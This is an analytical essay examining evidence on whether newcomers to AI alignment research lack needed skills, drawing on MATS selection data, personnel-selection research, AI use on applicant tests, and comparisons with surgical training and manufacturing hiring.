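The five-hour engineering test from the stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run is a more independent check on the composite, because MATS had no part in designing it. MATS reports that scores on this test correlate at 0.05 with the composite, 0.15 with the coding test, 0.15 with the software engineering grade and −0.17 with the mathematics grade. The intervals for the last three all include zero. The composite is based on a language model's grading of what applicants say they have done, and someone can describe an impressive project without being able to complete an unfamiliar one in five hours. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relation.

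This test also compares applicants with each other without setting a general standard. The six who got offers from the stream averaged 31.8, and the 80 it rejected after the test averaged 22.2. But other streams ranked about 23 of those 80. A hiring manager at the first stream could truthfully report that most newcomers she tested weren't good enough engineers, while other streams were competing for more than a quarter of those she rejected.

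MATS gave policy and governance applicants a writing test. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, from MATS, reports an AUC of 0.53 for the test among 82 people, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.69, so the test may be useful, useless or slightly misleading. According to MATS's summary, ranked applicants scored "visibly higher", but the table gives both groups an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. The policy analysis also wrongly describes analytical communication (AUC 0.66) as about as good a predictor of ranking as research skills (AUC 0.79).

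### Predicting mentors' scores and publications

MATS also tried to predict mentors' scores from everything it knew about each applicant, including test scores, education and skill counts. These features explained the 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation mentioned earlier. In the last two cohorts, the features also included reviewers' grades for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

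These percentages are too high because MATS tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them. The first cohort's model seems to have used five features, and the two later models nine. With only 55 to 67 people per model, random numbers in place of those features would still explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The usual adjustment for this reduces MATS's results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

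Those figures are still useful, since mentors' scores are noisy. If two mentors' scores for a fellow correlated at 0.65, knowing exactly how good she was would explain only about 65% of the variation in one mentor's scores. Range restriction also makes prediction harder. A programme that explains 12% or 23% of the variation from applications is doing better than chance, but will often be wrong about which of two fellows will do better.

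Reviewers' grades seem to matter more than automated counts. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four grades from human reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts. Counts of the skills a language model found in the same people's CVs explained 5% and 6%. After the same adjustment, the reviewers' grades explained about 12% in both cohorts and the counts about 1%. MATS points out that this comparison is unfair to its newer system, which also turns the counts into grades. Nobody has applied the full system to older applications to see whether it matches the human reviewers.

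Publications don't depend on a mentor's opinion, so they might seem a more objective test. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75 for predicting which fellows published after the programme. The strongest predictor in the last two cohorts was the reviewers' grade for publication record, which is plausible because people who have published before already know how to finish a paper.

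But the models don't show that applications predict publication. The summary gives about 50 to 80 fellows per cohort, while the table lists 42, 26, 21 and 87. With cohorts this small, models fitted to random numbers would have AUCs of roughly 0.70, 0.77, 0.89 and 0.75, assuming ordinary logistic regression with five features in the first two cohorts and nine in the others. MATS's AUCs are no higher. MATS warned that its figures were probably optimistic and would fall on new fellows, but its overview still presents publication record as a consistent signal.

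Publications are also a slow measure. Only 13 of the 87 fellows from the latest cohort had published within about six months, and someone who spends that time on a difficult question may not have a paper yet. Counting papers could even favor people with poor research taste, if easy questions lead to papers sooner.

### Selection methods in other jobs

Weak predictions are normal in other occupations too. For many years, personnel psychologists relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, in which work tests had a correlation of 0.54 with job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that this and many similar figures were far too high. The table uses the estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column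 gives the chance that someone who scores in the top half on a selection method will also perform in the top half on the job, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of top-half performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
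| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Most of the dispute over these revisions is about correcting for range restriction. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants, so researchers multiply the observed correlation by as much as 1.67. That can be right when the firm used the test to hire. But Sackett and colleagues point out that in about 80% of studies, researchers gave the test to employees the firm had hired in some other way. The spread of scores then usually shrinks by less than 10%, so the larger correction exaggerates how well the test works.

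Critics replied that existing employees' scores can be tightly bunched too, and that leaving out the correction makes useful tests look weak. They cited evidence that correlations are similar in studies of applicants and of employees. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) responds that this evidence mixes two kinds of applicant study. An older review of mental ability tests found an average correlation of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants whom firms hired without using the test, and 0.26 among those hired using it. Both sides accept a correction when researchers know how widely applicants' scores varied, but they disagree about what to do when researchers don't know this.

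MATS has its applicants' scores, so it can measure how much selection narrowed their range. Reviewers used its coding test to select people, so the test belongs with the studies where the average correlation was 0.26. But the usual correction for range restriction would leave a correlation of zero unchanged, so MATS would also need to model the other reasons people got in.

The revised estimates support using work tests and structured interviews in general, but they don't justify trusting any particular one. The typical range is 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and about 0.21 to 0.45 for work tests. A new test of research taste could fall outside the range for work tests, since few of the studies can have involved jobs where people choose their own research questions. Sackett and colleagues note that work tests are generally unsuitable for entry-level jobs where people learn the skills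 after they start. A newcomer who fails a test of project planning might still learn the skill quickly with a good mentor.

The evidence from other jobs can't show whether supervisors judge people accurately, because most of it treats supervisors' ratings as the measure of performance. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may leave out important parts of a job. Two of their critics noted that mental ability predicts skill at aiming and shooting a handgun better than it predicts supervisors' ratings of overall performance. The same problem affects MATS when it uses mentors' scores to decide whether a coding test works.

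### Tests that AI can pass

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI on the taste test scored as well as the top tier, but streams ranked only three of them, presumably because of the flags. Graders probably didn't catch everyone, and those they missed would probably have had high scores and no flag. If graders caught half, another 24 people used AI undetected, and many of them could be among the 55 in the top tier.

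A low score is still fairly good evidence that a newcomer did badly, but a high score may partly reflect a language model's work. Help from models also complicates the forecast that taste will become scarcer as AI takes over the execution of research. If models help applicants reach the top tier on a taste test, either models already have some of the judgement that employers want, or the test rewards something easier, such as a thorough answer. MATS could find out which by having models take the test alone and asking experienced researchers to judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

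AI-written text was much more common in the applications themselves. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* ran the detection tool Pangram on the written answers of 2,104 applicants to the summer 2026 programme. The tool flagged at least one answer from 772 applicants (37%). Rates ranged from 7% for one writing sample to about half for questions on technical governance. On the question with the most answers, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer the tool flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer looked human.

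The tool sometimes flags human writing, and MATS warns that it may be especially likely to flag people who use AI to correct their English. It's also unclear whether reviewers disliked AI-written answers or the people who submitted them were weaker in other ways. A manager who reads many vague, similar applications may conclude that newcomers can't think clearly about research, when many of the answers came from the same few models. She would be right about the applications, but they are weak evidence of the applicants' own ability.

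One response is to ban AI, but that makes a test less like the job. Tristan Hume described how Anthropic had tried to keep a test useful while letting candidates use AI in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). Hume is a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's models run faster. In his test, candidates had to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip, originally in four hours. More than 1,000 candidates had taken it since early 2024. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's own coding assistant.

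A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all the human solutions. Hume changed the test to start where the model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours. Hume next tried a problem based on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at work, and the model solved that too. Engineers had written a lot about similar problems, so the model probably had plenty of examples to learn from.

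The replacement is a set of puzzles inspired by programming games, which use a tiny, unusual set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume first tried, but newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.5 and may be able to pass the test. Hume was sorry to give up the realism of the original and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Research supports work tests largely because they resemble the job, so the correlation of 0.33 from older studies becomes less relevant as employers replace realistic tasks with strange ones that are hard for models.

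Hume reports that several of his team's best engineers came straight from their undergraduate degrees, with little on their CVs but strong scores on the original test. He doesn't compare them with similar people whom Anthropic rejected, so his account can't establish how accurate the test was. But it shows that some newcomers were ready for demanding engineering work, and that an employer relying on experience would have missed them. The job was performance engineering, so their success is weak evidence about whether beginners can choose good alignment research questions.

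The work left for these engineers includes difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying code that Claude has written. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. MATS's interviewees found some of the same skills missing in juniors who accept AI-written code uncritically. An employer could test for those by giving candidates a working but badly structured program written by a model and asking them to make it easier to maintain, with AI allowed. Engineers who don't know which candidate produced each version could then try to add a feature to it.

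Such a test would need to compare candidates' results with those of a model working alone, to show how much the candidates added, and with those of engineers in their second year at the organisation, to show what the job requires. Hume reports that one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate on the new puzzles, but an exceptional engineer is too high a standard for a beginner. If ordinary second-year staff did no better than applicants, the employer would have little reason to say that newcomers lacked the skill.

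## What happened when other professions checked such reports against measurement?

Nobody in alignment seems to have checked a gap that managers report against an independent measure of whether newcomers meet the standard the work requires. Other professions have made parts of that comparison, and surgery is the most useful case. People who took on newly trained surgeons complained that many couldn't work alone or design research, and other surgeons later rated trainees on individual operations.

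### Surgeons who couldn't operate alone

American general surgeons train for five years as residents, and about 80% then take a fellowship in a narrower field, such as weight-loss surgery. In spring 2012 the Fellowship Council, an umbrella organisation for these fellowships, surveyed all 145 of its programme directors, and 91 replied. *General surgery residency inadequately prepares trainees for fellowship* (Mattar, Alseidi and colleagues, 2013) reported that 21% of those who replied felt new fellows arrived unprepared for the operating room. On particular skills, 30% said new fellows couldn't remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery on their own, and 56% said they couldn't stitch with keyhole instruments.

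The most alarming figure is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, 66% of new fellows were "deemed unable to operate for 30 unsupervised minutes of a major procedure". But 2 Minute Medicine's *Study suggests many general surgery residency graduates unprepared for fellowship* reports that 33.7% of directors agreed that new fellows could do this and 42.7% disagreed. Those percentages fit 89 answers, with 30 directors agreeing, 38 disagreeing and 21 presumably neutral. The 66% therefore seems to include both the directors who disagreed and those who were neutral.

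It is also a share of directors, so it doesn't show how many fellows fell short. A director with one strong fellow and one weak one could have answered either way. The directors were recalling people who had arrived nine or ten months earlier. Among those who replied, 21% thought new fellows were unprepared for the operating room, but 54 directors didn't reply. Among all the directors surveyed, the share could be anywhere from 13%, if none of those 54 thought so, to 50%, if all of them did.

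Later accounts introduced further errors. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026, for the American College of Surgeons) cites the survey as showing that nearly 40% of new fellows lacked preparedness and a sense of ownership for their patients. The original figure was 38% of directors, not of fellows, and it concerned only ownership. The Hospitalist's *Training, not time, is the concern* reported that 56% of fellows could stitch, which reversed the survey's result. Anyone can catch these errors by looking up the survey's published percentages, but a third-hand claim that "managers say newcomers lack taste" is harder to check because the alignment interviews came with no counts.

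### Ratings after each operation

In 2017 Brian George and colleagues published a study that avoided most of these problems. They trained surgeons at 14 residency programmes to rate residents immediately after operating with them, and 444 surgeons rated 536 residents after 10,130 operations. A resident counted as competent if the surgeon chose either of the top two levels on a five-level scale, "practice ready" or "exceptional". The surgeons also recorded how much help they had given.

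The share of ratings that judged trainees competent at the operations general surgeons are expected to master rose from 12% in the first year of training to 77% in the last. MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees' readiness* gives results for particular operations. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* (Dann, Picart and colleagues, 2026) used the same rating system for harder operations on the stomach and oesophagus, with 1,694 ratings of final-year residents from 95 programmes.

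| Operation | Rated competent | Study and stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the appendix | 96% | George and colleagues, last six months |
| Five most commonly rated core operations together | 84% | George and colleagues, last six months |
| Less common core operations | 74% | George and colleagues, last six months |
| Removing part of the colon | 71% | George and colleagues, last six months |
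| Sleeve gastrectomy, which shrinks the stomach | 49% | Dann and colleagues, final year |
| Gastric bypass | 27% | Dann and colleagues, final year |
| Heller myotomy, which loosens the muscle below the gullet | 17% | Dann and colleagues, final year |

The ratings support the directors' claim that some graduates aren't ready to operate alone, but they suggest the gap is smaller for routine operations. Gallbladder removal was one of the five common operations, so its rate lay between 71% and 96%. In *Looking Beyond the Numbers*, Jensen, Anand and colleagues report that 84% of about 1,190 residents graduating in 2020 said they could definitely do it without help. So most graduates can probably remove a gallbladder, even though 30% of directors said new fellows couldn't.

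The directors look more accurate on harder operations. Many of them ran fellowships in the fields that Dann and colleagues studied, where surgeons rated residents competent in only 32% of the oesophagus and stomach operations and 41% of the weight-loss operations. But residents don't have to master these operations to qualify as general surgeons, and fellowships exist partly to teach them. A director can truthfully say that a new fellow isn't ready even if the fellow has learned everything her residency required. An alignment organisation may be making the same kind of complaint when it says that a recent graduate can't run her own research agenda.

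George's figures also suggest that residents can lack independence without lacking skill. In the last six months of training, surgeons rated residents competent in 84% of the five common operations, but stood back and only supervised in 33%. If the two figures cover the same operations, surgeons helped a resident they considered competent in at least half of them. Jensen and colleagues suggest reasons such as patients' wishes, shortage of time, and hospital and billing rules. A fellowship director may then correctly notice that a new fellow who has rarely operated alone hesitates, but more teaching of technique wouldn't solve that. Similarly, a junior researcher who has spent two years running experiments that other people chose may be poor at choosing them mainly because nobody has let her practise.

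Selection could explain a little of the directors' pessimism. *Factors influencing the decision of surgery residency graduates to pursue general surgery* (2015) covers 3,354 graduates. The 26% who went into general surgery were more confident about common operations than those who chose a specialty, and fellowship directors don't see that 26%. But greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater skill, and the effect can't be very large when most graduates take fellowships. Even if the most able 20% all skipped fellowships, the remaining 80% would average only about 0.35 standard deviations below graduates as a whole.

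Exam results give the fellowship directors stronger support. Frank Lewis, then head of the American Board of Surgery, told The Hospitalist that the failure rate on its oral exam had risen from 16% to 28% in a decade. Examiners might have become stricter, and an oral exam can't show how well someone handles instruments. But the failure rate doesn't depend on what the directors remember, and its rise suggests a decline that their single survey couldn't have detected.

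The operation ratings are less independent because they are still the opinions of surgeons who knew the residents and had helped to train them. Those surgeons had some reason to be generous, while fellowship directors had some reason to blame the earlier training. In the study by Dann and colleagues, differences between residency programmes accounted for 27–29% of the variation in competence ratings, which could reflect better teaching at some programmes or more lenient raters. Using the rating app is voluntary, so the rated operations aren't a random sample. The ratings still improve on the 2012 survey because surgeons rated specific operations straight away, and the results were then counted.

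### The complaint nobody measured

The directors' complaint about research most resembles the one made in alignment, but it was not checked this way. The directors felt that most new fellows couldn't conceive, design and conduct research projects, and Mattar described scholarship as the area with the most profound deficiencies. The later ratings cover only operations, which were the easiest part of the complaint to observe, so an alignment mentor can't use them to judge whether experts are right that beginners choose poor research questions.

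Surgical skill is also easier to measure than skill in alignment research. The American Board of Surgery lists 132 core operations, and surgeons broadly agree on what a well-performed one looks like. The residents in George's study received about 19 ratings each, whereas a MATS fellow may choose only one project in ten weeks.

Smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next or when to abandon a failing one, come up more often, so a mentor could rate one a week for each researcher. For the 126 people who received MATS offers in summer 2026, that would produce 1,260 ratings over a ten-week programme. Each rating would still be an opinion, but about a decision the mentor had just watched, and a second mentor could judge the same decision from a written record.

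Mentors would also need to say in advance what they expect. In *Current State of Pediatric Urology Training*, 65 specialists in children's urology said which operations a senior resident should manage with little or no help. About 91% expected this for revising a circumcision, but only 17% for repairing one common malformation of the penis. Residents had less independence than expected in every operation. Mentors could make a similar list of research decisions a fellow should be able to make alone by the end of a programme. If they couldn't agree on the list, each mentor would mean something different by saying that fellows fall short.

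Another surgical study bears on Teichman's claim that taste is both the most essential skill and the most elusive. *Surgical Trainee Performance and Alignment With Surgical Program Director Expectations* (Abbott, Krumm and colleagues, 2022) used ratings of 29,885 operations performed by 1,861 residents to compare how ready graduates were for each core operation with how important programme directors had ranked it. The correlation was only 0.22, so an operation's importance to directors was a weak guide to whether graduates could do it. If research skills are similar, mentors' agreement that taste matters is poor evidence that newcomers lack it.

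### Asking about named people

Directors seem much more satisfied when asked about individual residents. Grbic, Andriole and colleagues (2025), in *Program Directors’ Assessments of US Medical Graduates’ Transition to Residency*, analysed a survey in which directors report whether each first-year resident, identified by name, met overall expectations in the first six months. Of 29,461 residents, 3.2% did not meet expectations. The rate was 5.5% in general surgery and 6.2% in family medicine.

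By contrast, Lazar and colleagues describe a survey in which senior surgeons considered more than half of their younger colleagues unprepared for their new role, while 90% of younger surgeons said they had been prepared. Both surveys may be accurate, since these surgeons were fully trained and Grbic's residents had just left medical school. But it is also easier to answer from a stereotype or one memorable failure when the question is general than when a form lists each person by name.

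The 3.2% is probably too low. Directors rated only 57% of the eligible residents, and they may have avoided the weaker ones. If the unrated residents fell short three times as often as the rated ones, the overall rate would be about 6%. Directors had also chosen most of these residents and knew that the ratings would go back to the medical schools. Residents who stayed at a hospital affiliated with their own medical school fell short less often than others (2.4% against 3.4%), either because they were already familiar with the hospital or because its staff already knew them. Alignment employers who prefer people they have already worked with face the same ambiguity.

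This method would transfer to alignment more easily than ratings of operations, because it needs no agreed list of tasks. A programme could ask mentors whether each named fellow chose and scoped her project well enough for the work, and publish the count. The answers would still depend on each mentor's standard, but readers would know whether "fellows lack taste" meant 10% of them or 80%. Grbic and colleagues also recorded the weaknesses of the 934 residents who fell short overall. Of these, 72% had trouble completing tasks in an organised and timely way, and 56% had trouble deciding which diagnoses were most likely. A similar breakdown for fellows would show whether weak ones mainly choose bad questions or fail to finish their projects.

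### Vacancies in manufacturing

Employers' complaints about a shortage are easier to check than complaints about skill, because a shortage should leave jobs empty. Weaver and Osterman (2017), in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, tested the kind of claim Cappelli doubted this way. According to Assembly Magazine, they sent their survey to a random sample of 2,700 American manufacturing plants with at least ten employees in late 2012 and early 2013. They asked managers which skills the jobs required and whether the plant had vacancies lasting at least three months, rather than whether skilled workers were scarce.

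The Economic Policy Institute's *Employee vacancies among U.S. manufacturing firms* shows that about 76% of plants had no long vacancies. At 11% of plants, long vacancies amounted to more than a tenth of jobs. Weaver told the Illinois News Bureau that a skills gap could explain vacancies at no more than 16–25% of plants, whereas other surveys had reported figures above 60–70%.

Both kinds of survey could be accurate. A manager who fills a job after ten frustrating weeks can honestly say that skilled workers are hard to find, even though her plant has no long vacancy. If 65% of plants complained and only 24% had a long vacancy, nearly two thirds of the complaining plants had none. Similarly, an alignment manager's report that hiring is difficult doesn't show that her jobs stay empty.

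Some plants did have trouble hiring. Long vacancies were more likely at plants that needed advanced reading or mathematics, but not at those that needed computer skills, critical thinking or problem-solving. *Skills and Skill Gaps in Manufacturing*, a chapter based on the same survey, adds that low wages and frequent product changes contributed. Weaver and Osterman found that the supply of workers in the region didn't predict long vacancies, but that plants were most at risk if they belonged to a cluster of related firms or demanded highly specialised skills. They suspected that employers and workers were failing to communicate and coordinate, and warned against blaming the supply of labour alone.

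Alignment's shortage could still be real. Many alignment organisations are close together in a few cities and want very specialised people, the two conditions under which manufacturers struggled most. Manufacturers' success in finding problem-solvers also doesn't show that taste is easy to find, because production jobs rarely require anyone to choose a research question.

The method used in other professions applies to alignment research better than their results do. Someone could record when each alignment organisation advertised a research job, which skills it required and when it filled the job. If jobs that required independent research stayed open for six months while engineering jobs closed in six weeks, the claim of a shortage would be much stronger. But many organisations hire through personal connections without advertising, and those with no one to supervise a new hire may never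 open a post. Even a complete record could show only that there was a shortage, not what caused it.

### Managers who overruled a test

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested managers' judgement more directly in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied about 300,000 hires at 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, such as data entry and call-centre jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could overrule it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer.

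Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with employees who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. We would expect the opposite if managers had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed. Sometimes a manager passed over an applicant the test rated higher for one it rated lower, then hired the higher-rated applicant later. These higher-rated applicants tended to stay longer than the lower-rated ones hired first.

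These results are evidence against trusting managers' impressions over a good test, but alignment has no test with a comparable record. A MATS stream may be right to ignore the composite score, because it is only a modest guide even to what streams want. Length of employment is also a narrow measure of success. It matters a great deal to a call centre that keeps losing staff, but a fellowship ends after ten weeks for everyone, and a researcher who stays for years may be doing mediocre work. A call-centre manager might also knowingly hire someone who will leave early, because that person is good at the job.

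Alignment organisations could copy the record of exceptions. Whenever a stream accepts someone against a test's recommendation, it could write down its reason before the programme begins. Comparing these fellows with the others afterwards would help show which reasons were good.

### Records that predicted almost nothing

Records are sometimes no better than people's judgement at predicting later performance. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared residents' applications to five emergency medicine programmes with supervisors' assessments of 23 skills after the first year. The study included 418 residents but had complete data for only 213. National examination scores, medical school grades and even the programme's own ranking of its applicants were unrelated to the later assessments.

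The analysis did find three weak relations. However, it compared 12 selection factors with 23 skills, and about 14 of those 276 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance. According to the paper's results section, none of the three relations survived a correction for this, though its discussion says that one did. Even that one was too small to matter, since a resident who scored a standard deviation higher on a national examination was rated only 0.08 points higher on medical knowledge, on a scale that supervisors mark in half points.

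This looks a lot like the result for MATS's coding test, which helped people get in but didn't predict their mentors' scores, and the same explanations could apply. Selection may have hidden some of the factors' value, or the assessments, which varied significantly between programmes, may have been poor measures.

The warning largely applies to alignment too, because fellowships use the same two kinds of data. But alignment records have a better chance of predicting good research, because applicants' backgrounds vary more. Medical graduates have all taken similar courses and passed the same national examinations, while applicants to MATS range from undergraduates to people with long careers elsewhere, so their applications should differ in more ways that matter. To test whether those differences predict good research, a programme would need reviewers to judge the research itself without seeing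 the application or the mentor's score.
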